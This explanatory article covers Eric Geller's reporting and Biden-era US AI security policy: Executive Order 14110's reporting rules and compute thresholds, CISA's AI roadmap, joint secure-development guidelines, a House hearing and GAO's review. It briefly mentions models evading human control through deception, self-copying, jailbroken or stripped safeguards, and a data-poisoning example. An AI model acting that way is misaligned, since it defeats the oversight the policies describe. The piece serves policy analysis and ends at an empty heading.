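# Eric Geller's reporting on Biden-era federal AI security policy

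## Who Eric Geller is and what he reported

Eric Geller is an American journalist who covers the US government's cybersecurity policy from the Washington area. On 21 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, WIRED published his article on federal guidance about the risks of artificial intelligence and Donald Trump's promise to repeal the presidential order behind much of that guidance. President Joe Biden had signed the order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. It gave security work in particular to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cyber defence agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. Trump won the election and revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

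### Career

Geller grew up just outside Washington and graduated from Kenyon College in 2014 with a degree in political science. He then spent two years at The Daily Dot, an online news site. Roush's (2025) *Cybersecurity Dive hires Geller as senior reporter* lists his roles there as morning editor and political reporter. He joined Politico in June 2016. Writing about technology policy drew him to cybersecurity, according to *Eric Geller*, a biography that the radio network WPR took from Politico.

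At Politico, Geller covered policymaking at the White House and the Justice, State and Commerce departments, according to *Eric Geller*, his old author page at The Daily Dot. A speaker's note for *Beyond the Encrypted Content Debate*, a session at the internet policy conference IGF-USA, also lists the Department of Homeland Security, election security and corporate data breaches. NIST is part of Commerce and CISA is part of Homeland Security, so Geller had covered both parent departments before AI became a large part of their work.

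He then joined The Messenger, a general news site that opened in 2023, as a senior cybersecurity reporter. After it closed, he freelanced for about a year. He has written features for WIRED, The Wall Street Journal, the national security site The Cipher Brief, and The Record, a news site owned by the security company Recorded Future. In April 2025 he joined Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. Cybersecurity Dive's *Eric Geller* describes his beat as federal cybersecurity policy, critical infrastructure protection, the government's response to AI and other new technology, and the partnerships and tensions between government and business. By the end of October 2026 he had published 396 articles there, or about five a week.

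### The articles of 2023 and 2024

His output from the Biden years is much harder to trace. The only article on AI security confirmed to carry his byline is WIRED's *A Trump Win Could Unleash Dangerous AI* (2024). Vulners, a database of software flaws that also indexes security news, lists it under his name, dated 21 October 2024. Digi.no's *Trump-seier kan slippe løs farlig kunstig intelligens* (2024) summarised it for Norwegian readers the next day, and the technology site Futurism relied on it to identify the two provisions of Biden's order that drew most of the criticism.

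Geller wrote a second article that same month on a different subject. The Record's *The struggle for software liability* is about whether software companies should have to pay when flawed code causes harm. It relates to AI policy only indirectly, through the question of who should bear the cost of insecure products, but it shows in full how he works.

The confirmed list of Geller's AI security reporting therefore has only one entry, though he surely wrote more. The subjects and dates of his features for The Wall Street Journal and The Cipher Brief remain unconfirmed, and no account of his Messenger articles on AI has surfaced. The Messenger is probably the larger gap, because it was publishing both when Biden signed the order and when CISA (2023) issued its roadmap for AI in November 2023. If Geller covered either event as news, he most likely did so there.

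The site closed on 31 January 2024, after eight months. The Associated Press (2024) reported that its founder, Jimmy Finkelstein, told employees by email that the shutdown was immediate, and that some 300 journalists and other workers lost their jobs. By early evening, a blank screen with a contact address had replaced the home page. Links to individual articles led to the same screen, according to The Daily Beast's *Jimmy Finkelstein's The Messenger Is Shutting Down*, and a spokesperson did not immediately answer when asked whether reporters would lose their published work.

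The Messenger's articles disappeared unless someone had made copies. Alex Azzi, who edited the site's women's sports coverage, told Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, that everyone's work was gone by 7 p.m. that night. Azzi had saved about 30 stories to the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and had pasted freelancers' pieces into Word documents one at a time. She did this for her own writers, and even their collection was incomplete. Talya Cooper, a librarian at New York University, told Nieman Lab that such losses also remove evidence later writers could have used to check a claim. The agencies' own documents are therefore the firmer record of the events Geller covered in late 2023.

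### How policy reporting works

The software liability article is a good example of how journalism works because readers can see all its sources. Geller quoted by name a White House official, a software industry lobbyist and three outside experts, and drew on several public documents. These sources are useful for different purposes.

The official was Nick Leiserson, then an assistant director at the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. Leiserson told Geller that legal experts had urged the office to rely on lawsuits by injured parties, while officials were considering "a more regulatory approach", at least for setting the minimum standard for companies. He expected the office to finish gathering views by the end of March 2025 and declined to predict what would follow. A named official's statement is strong evidence of what an office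 is considering, because the official's reputation is at stake and readers can hold the official to it later. It is much weaker evidence of what the government will do, since the date Leiserson gave fell two months after his administration left office.

Officials also have programmes to defend. In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, Trump's national cyber director, argued that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans. Geller (2026) attributed this claim to him by name in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, so readers can treat it as advocacy.

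Washington reporters get much of their information from people they cannot name. In a briefing "on background", they may use what officials tell them but may identify the speakers only by a general label such as "senior administration official". The White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) is a transcript of one such briefing on AI and national security, from the same week as Geller's WIRED article. The speaker argued that countries like China saw the same military and intelligence uses for AI, so American agencies had to adopt it faster, and praised Biden's order of the previous year as a key step. Reporters can learn from such a briefing how the administration wanted the public to understand its policy, but readers cannot judge how much the speaker knew or had at stake, and no named person is accountable if the statement is wrong.

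Unnamed sources are worth using when they describe something their employer would rather keep quiet, such as a dispute inside an agency. The reader then depends on the reporter's judgment and on whether a document or a second person confirms the story.

Industry sources know their products and costs better than almost anyone in government, but they also have a direct interest in the outcome. Henry Young of BSA, a software trade group, told Geller that companies worried about liability might spend less time on more valuable work. This reliably represents the industry's position, but the prediction needs testing, and Geller put it to people with no product to sell. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, answered that governments had regulated cars without suing carmakers out of business. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, dismissed the related claim that the market already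 punishes careless vendors, citing some sellers of private network software as counterexamples.

Geller also reported who had met whom. The White House office held a symposium with legal experts in April 2024, and a few weeks later BSA hosted a meeting between the office's staff and BSA's member companies. Sharma, who attended the symposium, worried about regulatory capture, in which a government body comes to serve the firms it oversees. Attendees can confirm that the meetings took place, but whether they swayed the policy is an inference, which Geller attributed to Sharma and did not assert himself.

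Documents are Geller's most stable source material because their wording doesn't change from one interview to the next. Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy, for example, committed the administration in writing to making vendors liable when they neglect their duty of care to customers. Geller could also count how many recommendations the government had adopted from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of lawmakers and experts that Congress had set up. It had adopted roughly 80 percent of the commission's 82 recommendations, though not the one on liability. Documents can prove that an agency made a commitment or published advice, but a reporter has to go back to people, or to an auditor, to find out whether anyone followed through.

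In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) reported in October that CISA had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project. A list of participants can settle this, but the reason for the omission has to come from people involved in the decision.

### AI security and the agencies responsible for it

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, theft and tampering, and protecting everything else from attacks that use AI. An intruder might copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, or corrupt its training data. Geller's headlines from late October 2026 include an example of each kind of threat. One is about how hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure, and another is about how AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, help hackers "level up"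 without detailed instructions. AI safety is a broader term that also covers harm from systems nobody has attacked, and federal policy has often dealt with safety and security together.

In ordinary computer security, red-teaming means that ethical hackers search for a technology's weak points so that its makers can prevent later attacks, Fortune (2023) explained when Biden signed his order. With a language model, testers choose a harm, write prompts meant to produce it, record which prompts succeed and report them to the developer, who changes the model and tests again. Companies were already doing this in 2023, and they looked for disinformation and racism as well as security holes. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a more skilled tester with more time might succeed.

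CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend the networks of civilian federal agencies and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals, most of which private companies run. In *Artificial Intelligence*, CISA treats AI as a new kind of software with a long-standing problem: manufacturers failed to build security in and left customers to cope. Its remedy is a principle it calls "secure by design", which makes manufacturers responsible for security.

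CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but its role with AI companies is mainly advisory. Its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, for example, explains how AI developers and users can voluntarily share information about threats with the agency. CISA also joined the National Security Agency and foreign partners in publishing advice for organisations that run AI systems built by others.

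NIST does less operational work and has no enforcement role over AI companies. Its scientists and engineers develop measurements, testing methods and guidance, usually after asking industry and researchers for comments. According to *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a summary by the law firm Covington, Biden's order directed NIST and the Secretary of Commerce to develop guidelines and best practices for AI. The order also directed NIST to set standards for red-team tests.

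### Binding rules, voluntary guidance and executive orders

A company can face a legal penalty for breaking a binding rule but not, at least directly, for ignoring voluntary guidance from CISA or NIST. Guidance can still gain legal force if a government buyer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a law. Geller's article on software liability focused on a related problem, which is that someone has to define reasonably secure code before courts can hold a company responsible for insecure code. One proposal would have protected companies from lawsuits if they qualified through an existing government programme in which vendors attest to their practices. Companies and politicians argue over the wording of voluntary guidance partly because it may later become the standard used in a binding rule.

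An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch agencies, which must carry it out within the limits of the law and their budgets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 of the management and staffing requirements in Biden's order that were due by the end of March 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had acted on all 13. A new president can revoke an order with a signature and needs no vote in Congress.

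Private companies are harder to regulate by executive order, because a president can impose new duties on them only by using a power that Congress has already granted. The White House therefore began by getting voluntary commitments from leading AI developers in 2023 to let outsiders red-team their systems before release. Trump returned to that approach with an order in June 2026. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* says the order set up a voluntary framework for early government access to advanced models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that it does not compel companies to share information about those models.

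Biden's order required developers of AI systems that could pose major risks to notify the government and to share their red-team test results before release. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, which Michigan Public (2023) described as a Korean War-era law that expands presidential power, especially in matters of national security.

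## The security provisions of Executive Order 14110

The order's security provisions are in section 4, its longest section. Most of them gave work to government agencies. CISA, for example, had to help assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure. Section 4.2 also put duties on private companies. It told the Secretary of Commerce to make AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters report to the government, and to propose rules for cloud providers with foreign customers, as Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) explained in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*

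### Which models the order covered

The reporting requirement applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the model's weights) and works in a wide range of contexts. Self-supervision means learning from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word of a text.

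The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

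A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using these abilities. This matters because users can sometimes bypass safeguards with deceptive prompts, and a thief who has the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

A developer can count a model's parameters, but it is much harder to establish that someone could "easily" modify the model to help build a weapon, and the developer can't test for this until the model exists. The order therefore added a simpler trigger, the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate before training starts.

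### What developers had to report

Developers had to tell the government about their current and planned training of these models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and digital security protected them. They had to share red-team test results and describe what they had done in response.

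Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-team tests, the order required companies to report the results of any such tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether it could use software tools to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy or spread itself. This interim requirement covered only tests that a company "has conducted", so a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons would have had no result to report on that subject.

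Some accounts described the requirement as stricter than it was. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety*, published the day after the signing, reported that certain developers would have to submit their test results for government review before releasing a new model. Section 4.2 required reports "on an ongoing basis" but did not make release depend on them, and it gave Commerce no power to delay a model if the reports it received showed alarming results.

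Requiring developers to describe how they protect their weights also made little sense for those who publish them for anyone to download. The order dealt with these developers separately. Dougall and Ostrowski noted that it gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult companies, academics and others on the risks and benefits of such models and then send the president a report with recommendations.

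### Computing clusters and cloud providers

Companies, individuals and organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained AI models themselves. These reports would have shown the government where someone could train a large model, even if no developer had announced a plan to do so.

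The order also directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Each report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Because many customers buy through foreign resellers, the regulations also had to bar US providers from supplying any reseller that did not report such customers.

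Resellers would also have to check their foreign customers' identities. Under the order, their records would include customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses they used to access their accounts. Commerce could exempt a provider from these identity rules for a particular reseller, such as one that followed good security practices. None of the cloud requirements could take effect until Commerce wrote the regulations.

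### The compute thresholds

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genomes of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The requirement also covered any computing cluster in one data centre that had network links of more than 100 gigabits a second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

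Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads. The model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need:

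6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is about a third of the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the model on this ground. Training a model with the same number of parameters would have reached 10^26 operations at about 42 trillion tokens.

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second would take about 11.6 days to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters fall short of their theoretical speed, and at 40 percent of that speed the run would take about 29 days. A cluster with a hundredth of the reportable capacity could reach the biological model threshold of 10^23 operations in about 28 hours, so an organisation could train a reportable biological model without owning enough hardware to report.

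The interim test for cloud customers covered only training runs that exceeded 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer renting a cluster with half that capacity could have reached 10^26 operations in about 23 days at full speed without meeting the test.

### The legal basis

Section 4.2 drew on two laws. One, the Defense Production Act, was the basis for the duties on developers and cluster owners. It lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. It also allows the president to demand information, reports and records from any person, inspect their books and take sworn testimony, as far as this is necessary or appropriate to administer the law. The government can use this power to study whether industry can support national defence, which the law defines to include homeland security, energy production and space. Presidents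 had already delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

Commerce had to explain why a law about industrial supply covered safety tests of AI models. It argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI. The government therefore needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. Commerce said the government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. This argument applies more directly to a model that a military supplier might buy than to a consumer product, although a consumer chatbot that can find software flaws could also help a foreign intelligence service. Section 4.2 did not claim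 a power to license models, which would be much more intrusive than the law's power to collect information.

Biden issued the cloud provisions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, included in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he linked the provisions to an emergency over malicious hacking declared in April 2015.

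### The Commerce Department's survey and proposed rule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from developers of dual-use foundation models and owners of large computing clusters. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Defense Production Act generally prohibits the government from publishing the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government learned.

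On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed to replace this single survey with regular reporting. A company would have had to email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions about training, security and red-team results. The company would have had 30 days to answer and 14 days to correct any incomplete answer. A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

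The bureau also proposed changes to the thresholds:

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | More than 100 gigabits a second | More than 300 gigabits a second |
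| Cluster location | One data centre | No condition |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers can advertise a higher speed for chips that use it. The new wording prevented that higher figure from bringing a cluster over the threshold. Dropping the location condition would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings, if the links between them were fast enough.

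BIS also added a broad fourth category to the questions, covering other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks of national security concern. The proposed rule listed this category among the order's requirements, but the order's text contains only the categories on training, weights and red-team tests.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have had to report, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work.

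Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule. The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before Trump revoked the order. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the proposal, although the Defense Production Act stayed in force.

### Would the reports attract hackers?

Three weeks after the signing, Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) warned that the reporting requirement could weaken the security it was supposed to check. A government database of the measures protecting model weights would give hackers a guide to stealing them, and a list of computing clusters would give a hostile country targets for a cyberattack. The government had failed to protect sensitive records before, when intruders stole the information of tens of millions of people from the Office of Personnel Management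 in the mid-2010s.

Brookings recommended that Commerce write its rules assuming that foreign governments would steal the data, and ask companies only for very general information. Commerce later acknowledged that the reports were "extremely sensitive", promised to treat them as confidential, and asked the public how it should collect and store them. Legal confidentiality limits what officials may publish but doesn't protect the reports from hackers. The plan to receive quarterly notices by email was also a concern, because even a short notice could reveal that a company was about to start a very large training run.

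The danger was probably greater for the security descriptions than for the list of clusters, because large data centres are hard to hide. General answers would have reduced the danger but made it harder for the government to judge whether a company's defences were good enough. With no more than 15 companies reporting, Commerce could have kept the most detailed material off networked computers, or sent inspectors to read it at the companies' offices. The proposed rule left the method of filing detailed answers to later instructions.

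### Did the order rely too much on red-teaming?

Axios reported objections from people who thought policymakers expected too much of red-team tests. Ranjit Singh, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, pointed out that nobody had settled what AI models should be allowed to share, so testers often had no clear standard for failure. He added that red teams could not resolve larger questions about bias or fair use. His colleague Brian J. Chen argued that enthusiasm for red-teaming had pushed aside other methods, such as assessing a system's likely effects on the public. David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who also ran a security testing company, wanted more attention to models' algorithms and training data and less to their outputs.

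These criticisms apply well to the order's definition of red-teaming, which covered everything from discriminatory outputs to "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but less to the four interim subjects. Testers can give a model a program with a known flaw and see whether it finds and exploits the flaw, which is the kind of well-defined problem Axios considered suitable for red teams. As further checks, the order required companies to report on their security as well as their test results, and required the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. A more serious weakness was that companies tested their own models and, until NIST issued its guidance, chose which tests to run.

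### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's analysis of a later Biden rule on chip exports, describes the amount of computation used in training as only a proxy for what a model can do. The order's lower threshold for biological models already reflected this limitation, since a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), submitted when Commerce invited comments, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

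Evidence from 2026 has made the objection much stronger. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published data on its training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which now get more capability out of the same computation. These totals include the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, backslashN (2026) noted on the forum LessWrong. Commerce's proposed rule counted that stage too, so these models would have stayed below its threshold.

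In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the order's threshold would still have covered the models that mattered most when they came out, but missed models that were nearly as strong and used less compute.

The order directed Commerce to update the thresholds regularly to account for changes in technology. Commerce expected its updates to limit the number of additional companies that had to report, which implies raising the thresholds as AI development spread. But Anthropic's figures suggest that the model threshold would have had to fall to keep covering equally capable models. Lowering it would have a drawback too. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, warned that a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and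 favour richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at around 10^27, more than ten times what most of that year's Claude models used.

Radar Digital reported that Anthropic would rather combine several measures: what a finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These measures are closer to the dangers in the order's definition, but testers need a trained model before they can evaluate its abilities. A company can calculate its planned computation months earlier, so a compute threshold is still useful for deciding which companies to question first, as long as regulators don't treat every model below it as safe.

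## CISA's AI roadmap and guidance on secure AI development

The reporting requirement applied to a few large companies, while CISA's voluntary advice on AI security was for a much larger group, including small firms that build products on someone else's model.

### AI as software

CISA officials Lai and Spring explained the thinking behind this advice in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, published in August 2023, before Biden signed his order. They argued that AI is a type of software, so its makers should start with the security practices that other software makers already know.

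Most of these practices are ordinary. Companies should give each known flaw in an AI product a public identifier, so customers can look up whether it affects them. They should list a product's components, including the model and its data, in a "software bill of materials". Programs that open model files should guard against hidden code, because a downloaded model can carry instructions that run on the user's computer.

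Lai and Spring accepted that AI also has problems of its own. An attacker can craft an image that makes a self-driving car misbehave or hides an object from security camera software. But they thought such attacks matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure. Otherwise, someone who wants to change a model's output can break into the computer that runs it, and hackers have decades of experience breaking into computers.

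This order of priorities makes sense for a company that hasn't patched its servers, but it helps less with flaws in the model itself. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by rewriting a few lines, but a model's behaviour comes from its weights, so there may be no faulty line to fix. Privacy is also harder to protect. Attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, so Lai and Spring suggested restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. Under that rule, a hospital could not offer the public a chatbot trained on patient records.

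### The roadmap

CISA turned this argument into a plan in November 2023, within weeks of the order that gave it several of the tasks. The roadmap covered 2023 and 2024 and had five "lines of effort", each with specific commitments. For example:

- To use AI responsibly in its own work, CISA would compile an inventory of its AI uses and tell the public about it.
- To help secure other organisations' AI systems, it would put an AI flaw through coordinated disclosure as a trial. In this process, researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before hackers learn of it.
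- To protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, it would set up JCDC.AI, a group within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its existing partnership with industry.
- To work with other agencies and governments, it would write AI security guidance jointly with foreign partners.
- To expand its own expertise, it would recruit interns, fellows and staff who knew about AI.

CISA planned to judge much of its AI roadmap by its own activity. It would measure its protection of critical infrastructure by the number of publications and meetings that raised awareness of AI risks, and its international work by the share of guidance written with partners. These figures can rise while power companies remain as vulnerable as before. The measure for securing other organisations' systems was better because it depended on whether they followed CISA's guidance. CISA acknowledged that it had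 trouble finding good measures of effectiveness and promised more specific ones in its annual plans.

### The guidelines with Britain

CISA kept its promise of international guidance almost at once. On 26 November 2023, it published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The guidelines are backed by 23 agencies from 18 countries, including every G7 member but not China. Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development* described them as the first global agreement of their kind.

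Seventeen companies, universities and research institutes contributed to the guidance, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it also made the agencies less likely to ask for anything the companies strongly opposed.

The guidelines are mainly for "providers", the organisations that build AI systems, whether they host a model themselves or connect to another company's over the internet. CISA stressed that they apply to all machine learning, not only the most advanced models. A bank's chatbot might combine one company's model with another's data and volunteer-maintained software, none of which the bank's customers can inspect. NCSC and CISA therefore want each supplier to take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain, make the safest settings the default and warn users about risks it can't remove.

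The advice covers four stages: design, development, deployment and operation. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, is a risk at every stage. For example, an email company might train its spam filter on users' reports. Fraudsters could open thousands of accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam", so that the filter learns to let those messages through the next time the company retrains it.

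At the design stage, developers should work out who might attack the system and what damage could follow. They should ask whether the task needs AI, and limit what the AI can do by itself, such as changing files. The email company would recognise that attackers could exploit its users' reports and plan to check them before training, perhaps by ignoring reports from new accounts.

For the development stage, the guidance mostly covers suppliers and records. It advises developers to get data and software from verified sources, document where training data came from, and keep earlier versions so they can return to one they trust. It also advises them to record cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. The email company could use hashes to detect an intruder's edits to its stored data, but not to detect the fraudsters' reports, which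 were already false when they arrived.

At deployment, developers should protect the model and its infrastructure, prepare for incidents and release the system responsibly. The email company could test the retrained filter on known frauds before switching it on, and decide in advance who has the authority to withdraw it.

Once the system is running, developers should keep logs, monitor it, manage updates and share what they learn. A sudden rise in complaints about fraud might be the first sign of poisoning. The company could then restore an older filter, delete the false reports and warn other email companies. It would need to repeat its checks at every update, since fraudsters could try to poison the filter each time it is retrained.

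SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the guidelines a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security principles. That is largely true, and it follows from CISA's view that AI is software. A bigger weakness is that the guidelines are vague. For example, they say developers should apply "appropriate" checks to their data but don't specify how much checking is enough, so two companies could do very different amounts and both claim to follow the advice.

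### The House hearing

A House subcommittee questioned four industry witnesses about CISA's plans on 12 December 2023. *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2024), the hearing transcript, records support from both parties. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman, agreed that AI is software at its core and wanted CISA to add it to existing programmes. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat, was also pleased that CISA hadn't tried to start from scratch, and he urged his colleagues to reject cuts to the agency's budget.

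Ian Swanson, head of the security company Protect AI, supported secure by design but thought AI differed from ordinary software in important ways. He argued that a normal bill of materials doesn't adequately cover a model's data, algorithms and training, so CISA and NIST should create a machine learning version that does. A customer of the email company could learn from such a list that the company's filter relied on unverified user reports. Protect AI made software for producing these lists, so it stood to gain from the standard.

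Swanson also wanted the government to support rewards for researchers who find flaws in open-source AI software. Researchers in one such programme had found a flaw that let intruders alter or steal models in the registry where a company stores them. Swanson was inconsistent about his main statistic. In writing, he cited a study which found that nearly 80 percent of AI, analytics and big data systems use open-source software, but in the hearing he said that 80 percent of the components in AI were open source.

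Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM mostly wanted CISA to carry out its roadmap quickly, train its staff and find out where organisations were using AI. Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara, a data company whose parent group makes railcars and power grid equipment, worried that manufacturers would have to satisfy several agencies with overlapping requirements. He also asked CISA to give companies more help recovering from attacks.

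Moore and O'Neill disagreed about the roadmap's plan for a testbed, a controlled environment for trying out AI systems. O'Neill urged CISA not to build one, because the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation already had that job. O'Neill suggested that CISA could help them secure their testbeds and advise on what to test. In written answers after the hearing, Moore said CISA was uniquely placed to develop a testbed because it exchanged information with so many organisations and understood the risks to critical infrastructure. Those are good reasons for CISA to help design the tests, but it could help design them in another agency's laboratory, as O'Neill proposed.

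Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne, formerly Facebook's head of security, wanted companies to share more information. He said that hackers trade code and techniques, while lawyers stop hacking victims from talking. He proposed a blame-free system for reporting AI incidents, like the one NASA runs for near misses in aviation.

The witnesses also differed on regulation. Swanson wanted the government to require both makers and users of AI to identify and manage its risks. Stamos accepted some oversight of the most advanced models but thought most rules should deal with harm, such as discrimination by an insurer, whether or not AI was involved. He doubted that regulating a few large companies could stop misuse, because his Stanford students were already building generative models as coursework.

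Garbarino asked whether CISA had the expertise to support red-team tests of generative AI. Moore replied that CISA, like everyone else, was looking for more expertise. She said security staff could find flaws but would need help from data scientists to fix them.

### The exercises and the playbook

JCDC.AI held two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which officials and companies talked through how they would handle an attack. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* reported that Microsoft hosted the first in Northern Virginia in June. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco that autumn. Participants there worked through a simulated AI security incident aimed at the financial sector.

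Their feedback shaped the playbook that CISA published in January 2025. It has a checklist for reporting an attack in progress, another for reporting a newly discovered flaw, and directions for situations such as suspicious behaviour. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to it. A flaw in a popular model can affect every company that has built the model into a product, so an early warning from one company could protect many others.

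The playbook partly met Stamos's request for more sharing, but companies could still stay silent if their lawyers advised it. The playbook also depended on personal trust. Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that the exercises had let companies meet officials face to face and see that they would use information as expected. CISA director Jen Easterly and other senior officials were due to leave within days, when Trump took office. Alex Levinson, Scale AI's head of security, said his company would keep sharing information even if the new administration closed the programme.

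### What GAO found

The most thorough outside check on this work came from GAO in December 2024. Biden's order had given nine federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in the critical infrastructure sectors they oversee, and CISA had supplied a template. GAO compared all 17 assessments, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector, with six basic steps:

| Step | Assessments that fully completed it |
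|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 of 17 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 |
| Match those measures to specific risks | 0 of 17 |

The main gap was that only one assessment included the likelihood of events, which an agency needs to decide which risks to tackle first. For example, a water company might face a 1 percent chance each year of an attack on its AI controls that would cost $50 million, and a 20 percent chance each year of a software failure that would cost $5 million. The expected annual loss is $500,000 from the attack and $1 million from the failure, but an assessment based only on damage would rank the attack as ten times worse.

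The agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of data on such a new technology. GAO also faulted the template, which left out likelihood, the level of risk and how remedies matched risks. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but it still didn't fully cover likelihood.

Despite these gaps, the assessments identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also drew on CISA's analysis of the assessments in its April 2024 safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure.

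DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to improve the guidance and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. That was too late for the second round of assessments, due at the end of January. Trump revoked the order that month, which removed the requirement for the agencies to do the assessments.

### CISA after the staff cuts

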